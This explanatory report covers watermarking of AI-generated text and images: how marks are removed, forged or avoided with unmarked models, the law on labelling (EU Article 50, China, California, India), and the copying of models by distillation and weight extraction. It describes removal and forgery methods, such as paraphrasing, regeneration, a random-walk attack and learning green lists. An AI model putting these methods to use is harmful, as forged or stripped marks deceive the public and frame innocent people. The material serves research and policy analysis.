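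Nemecek and colleagues want companies to disclose their settings, release matched samples with and without the watermark, and give accredited auditors access. They also want detectors that work across companies. Auditors could get detailed scores under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets only a yes or no. This would give attackers little extra help and let someone outside the company measure how often the detector is wrong.

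## How easily can a watermark be removed, forged or avoided?

A watermark survives ordinary copying and sharing much better than deliberate attempts to get rid of it. People can remove it from AI-generated content or avoid it by using a model that never adds one. They can also forge a company's watermark on work that a human made.

### Removing a mark from text

A text watermark is a pattern across neighbouring words, so changing one word also weakens the evidence from others. In a green-list scheme, each token's green list depends on the token before it, so after a replacement, both the new token and the next one are green only by chance. If a share s of the tokens survives, scattered through the text, about s² of the signal remains.

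In the earlier example, 65% of 200 tokens were green and the score was z = 4.2. Suppose rewriting lowers the green share to 55%. The score falls to

z = (110 − 100) / √50 ≈ 1.4,

and about one unmarked text in thirteen scores that high by chance. At a green share of 55%, z is 0.1 × √T, so the detector would need about 1,600 tokens, or 1,200 words, to reach a score of 4.

In this example, changing about 42% of the tokens leaves a third of the signal. SynthID-Text generally uses the last four tokens to score the next one, so five in a row have to stay unchanged, and changing about 20% of the tokens would also leave a third of the signal. These figures assume random changes, but real paraphrases often keep whole phrases, which preserves more of the mark. Even so, Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's textGrain fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed.

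*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) used freely available software to paraphrase texts in which a detector had found a watermark. Paraphrasing removed every green-list mark, every mark from Unigram (a variant that uses one green list for the whole text) and 58 of 59 SynthID-Text marks. But the SynthID-Text marks were weak even before paraphrasing, when the detector found only 20% of them and wrongly flagged 5.4% of human texts. The test used a version of SynthID-Text from a research toolkit, and Google's own service may do better. An independent 2025 test that the paper cites still detected SynthID-Text about 50% of the time after paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

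Removing a watermark takes little skill. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on six families of text watermark. The attack that removed the most watermarks rewrites only the passages most likely to carry the signal. But when the result also had to pass an automatic test of writing quality, the best method was to ask a language model to rewrite the whole text.

Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, though it expects some of the watermark to survive light editing. It adds that people could dispute whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point only if a person did the rewriting, because text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

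Many people want to remove these watermarks. Within days of Anthropic's announcement that Claude would watermark text, programmers were promoting removal tools, and one project on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than 4,500 stars. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that these tools often only delete metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark uses neither, so such a tool would leave it intact. Nobody could check the sellers' claims at the time because Anthropic had not yet released a detector.

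### Removing a mark from images

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MarkNull*, describe three classes of attack on image watermarks:

- *Distortion* means ordinary edits such as compression or rotation. Developers design their marks to survive these, so the effect is usually limited.
- *Regeneration* means having an unmarked AI model rebuild the picture. The software reduces the picture to a compact description, often adds some noise, and generates it again. The new picture shows the same scene but loses much of the faint pattern. More noise removes more of the mark, along with more of the original detail.
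- *Adversarial attacks* search for small changes to the picture that mislead a detector.

The "Erasing the Invisible" contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested how well such attacks work. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes two tracks with 300 watermarked images each. Contestants in one track knew the watermarking method but not its settings, while those in the other knew neither. The organisers measured how many watermarks a detector could still find at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and combined several measures of how much the attacks had degraded the images.

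To remove StegaStamp, a watermark designed to survive printing and photographing, the winners used a neural network fine-tuned on pairs of images to suppress the mark's traces. The team that placed fifth out of 65 participants removed the mark from all 150 of its test images with little loss of quality, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025).

Keeping the watermarking method secret may not help much. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise the method from the picture, without the key or detector. An attacker can then choose a suitable second watermark to overwrite the first.

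UnMarker, an adversarial attack from 2025, is meant to remove any image watermark. According to *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), it first disrupts fine detail, where many marks are hidden, then changes groups of neighbouring pixels together to reach marks that developers have spread across an image's broader textures. UnMarker is slow. *DeMark* (2026) reports that it takes up to five minutes per image and noticeably reduces quality, while Cao and colleagues list more than ten minutes.

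How well UnMarker works depends on the test. Cao and colleagues call it ineffective against marks such as Tree-Ring, which are hidden in an image model's starting noise. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared it with ordinary AI image editors on Tree-Ring pictures made from 100 prompts. Without cropping, one version of UnMarker left about 96% of the marks detectable, and OpenAI's GPT-4o removed more. When UnMarker also cropped the pictures by 10%, only 18% remained detectable, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. Cropping may have helped so much because Tree-Ring's pattern depends on position.

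Cao and colleagues' MarkNull attack is faster and works on more kinds of watermark. It needs a public image model, but not access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method. Across nine watermarking methods, it reduced the share of correctly read bits to 53%, when guessing would give 50%. For a 48-bit signature, that would be about 25 correct bits, far below the 41 matches in the earlier example. A quicker version takes half a second per image.

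Cao and colleagues also tested both versions on Google's SynthID and removed the mark every time, though they used only 20 images. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%, which would still be high enough for most people who want to remove a mark.

Newer watermarks resist many attacks. *SERUM* (2026) tested its own watermark on 10,000 images and detected it more than 99% of the time after four kinds of regeneration. Detection fell to about 89% after a stronger version of one of them. The most destructive attack used a video generator, which left 58% of the marks detectable in a sample of 2,000. These results allow a 1% false positive rate, ten times the rate allowed in the NeurIPS contest. SERUM also appeared five months before MarkNull.

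An attacker who removes a watermark may leave other evidence behind. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found that several kinds of removal software consistently left traces that a separate detector could find. Such traces could expose someone trying to pass a picture off as an ordinary photograph. But they show only that software has processed the picture, and investigators would have to keep up with new removal methods.

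### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that better engineering can only go so far. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. Under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the developer keeps the key and the method secret:

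- The attacker can judge whether a new answer to a prompt is at least as good as the old one. The watermarked model itself might serve as the judge.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other. A much weaker model that fills in a few missing words may be enough.

The attacker starts with the marked answer and makes a small random change, keeping it if the judge finds the result no worse and otherwise discarding it and trying another. Repeating this produces a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the current answer no longer depends on the marked one, so it contains no information about the key.

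The detector's false positive rate completes the proof. If that rate is ε, the detector flags at most a share ε of answers that have nothing to do with the key. The end of the walk is such an answer, so it escapes detection with probability close to

1 − ε.

To catch more of these answers, the developer would have to accept more false accusations. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about half this probability, because its second assumption covers only answers of at least median quality. If the walk needs t steps and each change preserves quality with probability p, the attacker needs about t/p attempts.

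The final answer doesn't have to be a paraphrase. A student who wants to cheat needs any essay that would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news passages written by Llama 2, using a weaker model to suggest replacement phrases. They then used GPT-4 to compare the altered passages with the originals. Scores in the table can range from −1, if GPT-4 always rated the original much better, to +1, if it always rated the altered text much better.

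| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, a distortion-free method | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

When the weaker model wrote the passages alone, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked original in all 40 cases, so the attack depended on a good judge to choose among the weaker model's suggestions. A similar attack on images, which repainted small squares one at a time, also made Meta's Stable Signature watermark hard to detect.

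The theorem doesn't rule out what Zhang and colleagues call *weak* watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. A mark that survives cropping and compression, for example, is possible and can be useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that removal takes little computation, since a long document might need a very long walk. The experiments stopped once the average score was below the usual 5% threshold, so they did not show that a walk can erase every trace of a watermark.

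The second assumption may be harder to meet for some content. If a propagandist needs a picture of a particular politician in a particular place, the judge has to check those details as well as the picture's quality. If a prompt has only one good answer, the walk cannot move to another, but there is also no choice of answers in which to hide a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues expect better models to favour the attacker, because those models will be better judges of output quality. They also imagine a user who asks for an essay that meets an arbitrary numerical condition so strict that only one good essay satisfies it. A model that could follow that instruction would have no choice of wording left, so it could not add a watermark. The models of 2023 could not follow such an instruction.

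### What cryptography can prove

Also in 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed a text watermark with a cryptographic guarantee that no efficient program without the key can distinguish marked output from normal output. The watermark therefore causes no loss of quality that such a program could measure. The guarantee does not cover removal, so it is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

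Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, define this property for images as a game. A program receives many marked and unmarked samples, then one new sample, and guesses which kind it is. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient program satisfies

|P(correct guess) − ½| ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is a security setting that the developer can raise, and negl(λ) is an amount that soon becomes too small to matter as λ grows.

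Undetectable watermarks can still be easy to remove. In one method, the key determines which numbers in an image's starting noise are positive and which are negative. The pattern of signs looks random, so nobody can see the mark. But an attacker who knows that the method relies on signs can make small changes aimed at flipping them. Error correction stops working once too many signs have flipped.

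An earlier defence hid the pattern behind a secret mathematical rotation. Its designers proved that no efficient attacker without access to a detector could do better than adding random noise. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker who can submit a batch of images to a detector can recover the rotation and then use it against every later image. Google now lets the public use its detector, so this attack is a realistic concern for any company that adopts such a scheme.

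Lee and Chang's own scheme uses a new rotation for each image. They proved that an attacker with batch access can do no better than someone adding random noise √2 times as large. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the last answer. It shows that carefully chosen changes have little advantage over random ones, but not that the mark survives large changes. It is therefore consistent with the impossibility theorem, in which the attacker can change the original as much as the judge allows.

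### Forging a mark

A forger can learn a watermark from examples. To forge a green-list text watermark, the forger collects a large amount of marked text and compares its word choices with those of an unmarked model. If one word follows another much more often than expected, the second word is probably green after the first. The forger can then use a table of these preferences to write text that the detector accepts, without learning the key.

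Li and colleagues tested a forgery method of this kind that also uses the probabilities the marked model gives to each word. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forged texts, but only 47% to 64% also passed a test of writing quality. Many services don't reveal word probabilities, but Li and colleagues describe another method that doesn't need them. *DITTO* (2025) instead trains a second model on the first model's marked output, so that the second model picks up the mark along with the style.

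Making a watermark harder to remove can also make it easier to forge. A watermark that depends on fewer preceding words survives editing better, but a forger has fewer patterns to learn. Unigram is the extreme case because it ignores preceding words entirely, so a forger has to learn only one list.

Attackers can also forge or remove image watermarks. *WMCopier* (2025) learns a company's watermark from a collection of its images and adds it to other pictures, without access to the detector. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) needs only one marked image. It trains a model to recognise the unnatural patterns that watermarks tend to leave, then uses that model to remove or copy the mark.

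Marks that are part of the generation process are harder to copy this way, and *Robust Watermarks Leak* (2025) reports limited success against Tree-Ring. But *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes another attack that recovers the starting noise of a marked picture and uses it to generate a completely different picture that carries the same mark.

The easiest way to put a false mark on human work is to run it through the official service. Anthropic warns that Claude marks even text that it only translates or summarises. A classmate could have Claude translate someone's essay and then present the marked translation as evidence of cheating.

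Forging a watermark harms people who have done nothing wrong, because it creates false evidence against a particular person or company, while removing one only hides where something came from. A forged watermark on a genuine photograph of police violence could persuade the public that the violence never happened. A forger could also put a company's watermark on illegal images to damage its reputation or get it into legal trouble. *WMCopier* stresses this second danger.

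Accidental detector errors can do similar damage. In October 2026, Google updated its detector after Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said AI had not been used.

Developers can make a watermark harder to forge by tying it to the content. *MetaSeal* (2025) uses cryptography so that a mark copied onto a different picture no longer matches. A company can also change its keys regularly, which would make a forger start again, but the company would then have to check old content against every past key. If each key has a false positive rate of 1 in 40,000, checking ten of them raises the overall rate to as much as 1 in 4,000.

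### Models that never add a mark

People can avoid watermarks by using an open-weight model. The text methods described so far and image marks added to finished pictures both rely on software outside the weights, which anyone running a downloaded model can leave out.

People can also use an unmarked model to remove watermarks from other models' text by paraphrasing it. One good open-weight model without a watermark would be enough for this, even if every closed service watermarked its output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* lists such models as an obstacle alongside removal and forgery.

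Researchers are therefore trying to build text marks into the weights. One approach trains the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, so that it favours the watermark's chosen words without extra software. Another makes small changes to the weights that leave a statistical trace in the text. *MarkTune* (2025) improves the second approach by rewarding the model for a stronger signal and penalising any loss of text quality. Its marks perform nearly as well as those added by separate software, and the paper reports that they withstand both text edits and changes to the model.

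*MarkTune* is promising, but people change downloaded models in many ways, often without considering the watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested several earlier methods against common changes. The marks mostly survived compression of the weights but fared poorly when the researchers merged the marked model with an unmarked one that made up 70% or more of the mixture. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the marks held up fairly well in general text but became much weaker in mathematical text. A company that adapts a model for one kind of work may therefore weaken the mark in the text it produces most.

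*OpenStamp* (2026) tests its watermarks against deliberate removal by fine-tuning Llama 2 on up to about 60 million tokens of web text. That is about 0.003% of the two trillion tokens Meta used to train the model. Surviving this test would show that a watermark can resist a small amount of fine-tuning, but a determined user could train for much longer.

Even a permanent watermark would affect only models whose developers chose to add it. Copies of older, unmarked models would still be available, and developers outside a law's reach could keep publishing new unmarked models.

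### What a mark can still show

Most people who share a fake picture don't run removal software on it first. In the summer of 2026, an AI-generated image of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. Fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived even though people had posted screenshots of the picture on several platforms.

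A watermark is useful only if the checking software reports it correctly. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot three times about a doctored image of a woman crying that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that someone had manipulated the image with Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) found that Gemini missed the watermark in a video if the user had first uploaded an unmarked image. Lead Stories suspects that the chatbot mixed up results from the underlying detector, and recommends starting a new chat for each item.

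If the detector finds no mark, the content may still be AI-generated. Suppose a share a of doubtful pictures are AI-generated, and the detector finds a mark in a share m of those. Ignoring false positives, the probability that a picture with no detected mark is AI-generated is

a(1 − m) / (1 − am).

If half of the pictures are AI-generated and 60% of those have a detectable mark, a picture without one has about a 29% chance of being AI-generated. Among pictures from people who take care to avoid detection, only 5% of the AI-generated ones might have a detectable mark, so finding no mark lowers the probability only from 50% to about 49%.

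Detectors could therefore make careful deception more convincing. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (TIME, 2026), Ziv warns that people may place false confidence in content these tools present as genuine. A newspaper that detects no watermark in a doubtful photograph still has to find out who took it, when and where.

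## What do labelling laws require, and do they work?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, and deployers, the people and organisations that use one for more than private purposes. Providers must mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text to the public. Because people cannot see the provider's mark, an image may still fool viewers even if the provider has complied.

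### What Article 50 requires

Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that AI made or altered the content. Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and the law allows for cost. A provider may therefore still comply with the law even if a good removal program can strip its watermark.

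The duty does not cover systems that only help with editing and leave the user's material substantially unchanged, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) also exclude translations, source code, short outputs and data that passes only between machines, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

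Deployers have to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the guidelines' broad interpretation of "existing", a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can count. An advertiser can show a real product against an AI-generated background without a label, but needs one if AI makes the product look better than it is. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical can carry the disclosure somewhere less intrusive, such as the credits.

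The labelling duty for text is much narrower. It covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted article without a label once an editor has checked it.

Both duties began on August 2, 2026. The amended Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking. Deepfakes made before August 2 need no label. For text, the cutoff depends on when it was published, not when it was made.

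Breaking either duty can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum given in some reports applies to a separate ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban also took effect on December 2 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

National authorities do much of the enforcement, and they have barely started. Poland's AI office opened on October 28, almost three months after the duties began. 凤凰网科技 describes it as the first national enforcement body in the EU to start operating.

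### What the code of practice adds

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), which the Commission published on June 10, sets out the technical detail for providers. Signing it is voluntary. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate for showing compliance with Article 50.

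That judgement lets signatories rely on the code's measures in every EU country, whereas a company that chooses other methods has to prove their adequacy to each national authority that asks, the European Commission explains. Authorities may also treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine, according to Reed Smith. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so an authority can still investigate a signatory.

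Signatories put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs. Bontcheva and colleagues combine the two because no single technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. Signatories may also keep logs of past output, but logs alone are never enough. A company may switch to a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two together.

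Signatories also promise to keep any metadata they recognise on uploaded files, as far as technically possible. They agree not to offer or advertise tools for removing marks, though people who sell such tools are unlikely to sign.

The code asks a good deal of detectors:

- Each signatory has to provide a free detector that covers every kind of mark it uses. Smaller services may charge very heavy users, but never regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups.
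- If the public may see the content, the public gets the detector. For plain text, companies may limit access to verified experts until more reliable methods exist.
- The result has to say whether it rests on metadata or a watermark. Users can download a signed copy with a timestamp and a hash of the item, which would help a journalist prove later what the detector reported.
- The company must delete uploaded content straight after the check.

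By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common way to query each other's detectors, mark content with a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use, or build a shared detector. With any of these, a teacher would not have to check an essay with each AI company separately.

The code is weakest on how reliable the marks must be. Signatories have to demonstrate low error rates on varied samples and test the marks against paraphrasing, screenshots and deliberate removal, but the code sets no maximum error rate. One company could accept a false positive rate of 1% and another 0.01%, and both could call their rate low.

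Until the field agrees on benchmarks, signatories test their own systems and can choose whether to bring in outside experts. National authorities can demand the documentation and access to the detector, which is more than the public gets, but they need staff who can tell when a test makes a system look better than it is.

### Who signed, and who did not

By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The part for deployers was signed by 219, including Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania. About half of those who had signed by the end of July were small or recently founded companies.

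The published list does not include xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, or the image-generation company Midjourney. Article 50 still binds them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to show compliance in their own way.

### A gap for open-weight models

Article 50 applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is only part of one. Reed Smith reports that the final guidelines apply the marking duty to open-source systems but not to open-source components, including models that are not complete systems. A company that builds an image service on a downloaded model has to mark the service's output. The developer that published the model has no such duty, although the code encourages developers to build watermarking into their models.

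If someone runs the same model at home, perhaps nobody has to mark the result, but the person may still have to label it. William Fry's *Part 1* reports that the exception for personal use was narrow in an earlier draft of the guidelines. Under that draft, someone who shared a deepfake of a local politician on social media to criticise the politician's decisions would have to label it, even though the use seems private, because it could influence public debate.

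Maris, an analyst at the Open Source Initiative, questioned whether open-source models could feasibly be required to mark their output, but thought it was enough that the duty applies only once a model is on the market. Anyone can delete marking software that comes with a download, which partly supports the objection. But a developer could still include the software and switch it on by default, which would mark the output of users who never change the settings.

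### How other countries divide the work

China, California and India have rules that overlap with the EU's but assign more of the work to platforms. China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. India amended its Information Technology Rules, effective February 20, 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, the same week as Article 50.

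| | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Required, including for longer text | Required in file metadata; watermarks encouraged | Required for images, audio and video | Metadata with an identifier, where feasible |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | Content that could mislead people, including some text | Providers must offer users the option | Required for realistic synthetic images, audio and video |
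| Who is liable | Providers and deployers | AI services, platforms and users | AI services with over a million monthly users | Mainly platforms and services that offer AI tools |
| What platforms must do | Nothing specific if they only host content | Check for marks and add labels | From 2027, keep provenance data and show it | Large ones must ask uploaders, check their answers and add labels |

China's rules go furthest in dealing with uncertainty about whether content is AI-generated. If a file's metadata shows that AI made it, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader says they used AI, the label says the content may be AI-generated. If neither is present but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This allows platforms to label AI content that has no mark, but it also means more human-made content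 is wrongly labelled. A Chinese AI service can also provide output without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

India relies on the threat of liability. A large platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal protection against claims over what users post. This gives platforms a strong incentive to check uploads, and perhaps also to label content that doesn't need it.

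California deals with open-weight models more directly than the EU does. From January 2027, sites that offer model weights for download must not knowingly provide systems that fail to add the disclosures the law requires. The rule could affect sites such as Hugging Face, but not copies that people already have.

European platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers, even if they display labels. Article 50 does not require them to preserve the mark a company puts on a picture or to show it to viewers, though the guidelines and the code encourage them to preserve marks. The EU's separate Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce certain risks, and a regulator might use it to press for labels.

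### Do companies and platforms do it?

Before the labelling duties began, only 38% of 50 widely used image generators adequately marked their output in machine-readable form, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). Many of the systems came from small companies that built on another developer's model, so a developer that adds marks at the model level can fix many services at once.

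The large companies have since acted. By December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that watermark text. This is the company's own account, and the number of models does not measure how often the watermark survives.

Platforms did worse than the leading AI companies in tests from 2025. *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same year, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on several large platforms and found that about 30% were labelled. Both tests predate the new duties, so they provide a baseline rather than a measure of compliance.

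A label reaches the viewer only if every step works. If a share m of AI-generated items carry a mark, a share k of the marks survive uploading, and the platform shows a label for a share d of those, then the share of items that viewers see with a label is

m × k × d.

In a made-up example, AI companies mark 80% of AI-generated items (m), platforms keep 50% of those marks (k), and they display 50% of the marks they keep (d). Viewers would then see a label on 20% of AI-generated items. If AI companies marked every item, this would rise only to 25%. If platforms instead kept and displayed every mark, it would rise to 80%. The EU's most detailed requirements apply to marking, the step where improvement would add the fewest visible labels in this example.

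### Undisclosed advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns have an incentive to leave labels off AI-generated advertisements. Groups spent $187 million promoting such advertisements in the November 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

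Not all of these advertisements were deceptive. Some used AI in place of ordinary stock footage, which Article 50 might not require a campaign to label. Others were deepfakes, such as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate, and a European campaign would have to label a deepfake like that.

A hidden mark would not have helped someone watching these advertisements on television. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to offer a visible label but lets the user choose whether to include it, so it would not have forced the campaigns to show one. To ensure a label when a campaign does not want one, a law has to put the duty on the advertiser, the broadcaster or the platform.

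### What labels do to readers

A label's design affects whether people understand it. The EU tested icons in several member states, and people noticed all of them. But Bontcheva and colleagues report that icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer than those without, so the official set includes "AI generated" and "AI modified" versions.

Labelling content as AI-generated can make people trust it less even when it is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not they were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying "false". Many participants assumed that AI had written the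 whole article without supervision. Labels that explain how much AI contributed might therefore cause less unwarranted distrust.

Labels may do little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on policy questions. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although most believed the label. This result does not show that labels on fake photographs are useless, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

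Labels on some items can also make people trust the rest too much. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines. People who saw these warnings rated the unlabelled false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when some true headlines carried a "verified" label, probably because participants no longer took a missing warning as approval.

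These warnings were about truth rather than AI, and the size of the effect could differ for AI labels. But if platforms label AI images, people may similarly assume that an image without a label is a photograph, which is unreliable while platforms miss most AI-generated items. Signed metadata from cameras could serve as the "verified" label, and California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer it from 2028.

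### Do the laws burden only honest people?

Critics can make a good case that labelling laws hurt honest users more than propagandists. A propagandist can use an unmarked model or remove the mark, so the loss of readers' trust falls on honest users who leave it in place. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something. The people who most want attention therefore have the most to gain from hiding the label.

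Honest users may also have their own writing marked as AI text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that companies could add an AI watermark to a press release by using Claude only to tidy it up or translate it. The EU guidelines exclude translations and the Act exempts light editing, but Anthropic watermarks all the text that a supported model generates, which is simpler than judging each request. This part of the burden therefore comes from how a company chose to comply. Detectors could reduce it by reporting "Claude processed this text", which is fairer than "AI wrote this".

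Another complaint is that watermarks make writing worse. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code exempts. Bontcheva has an interest in defending the code, but Google's test on 20 million Gemini responses also suggests that watermarks don't make ordinary prose worse.

The main argument for the laws is that they help against careless people, such as those who pass on a fake picture somebody else made, rather than determined ones. If the large services mark everything by default, fact-checkers can identify many such pictures without help from the person who posted them. The law has also changed what companies do. OpenAI held back its text watermark for years while marking was voluntary, and adopted one once the EU required it.

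A campaign that strips the watermark from a deepfake still has a duty, as its deployer, to label it. An investigator can use invoices, emails or a witness to prove that the campaign used AI to make it. The duty can be enforced against a party, company or broadcaster with an address in the EU, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous account abroad.

The claim that labelling laws burden only honest people is too strong for images and video, where marks often survive casual sharing and a false picture can do harm within hours. The claim is closer to the truth for text, because a paraphrasing tool removes most text watermarks, the public cannot use the detectors, and the people most likely to keep the mark are those who used AI openly or only to correct their grammar.

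## Can a stolen or copied model be recognised?

A thief can offer a stolen model through a new chat window under a new name, and the owner can then see only its answers. The owner may want to prove that someone is running the model's exact weights, fine-tuned a new model from them, or trained a separate model on its outputs. A fine-tuned copy still has weights close to the original's. A model trained on outputs may have a different size and architecture, so there may be no way to compare its weights with the original's. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats modified and distilled models as separate detection problems.

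### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The developer then discards the poor answers and fine-tunes a "student" model to predict the good ones token by token. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters investigation, AsiaOne, 2026) describes this project and reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

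Developers also distil their own models. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash models, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee.

Distillation copies behaviour, but an attacker can also recover some actual weights through a service. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024. A language model's last layer computes its scores for the next token as

l = Wh,

where h is a list of d internal numbers and W is a table of weights with one row per token. A model may return 50,000 scores, but if d is 1,024, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 1,024 columns. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 complete lists can therefore work out d, and then W up to an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20. The other layers stayed hidden, so this was far from a working copy.

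### The harvesting campaigns of 2026

The six companies that US agencies accused in September 2026 were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

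Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gives figures for five companies. The daily averages below are correct only if the counts for May to July cover all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
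| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

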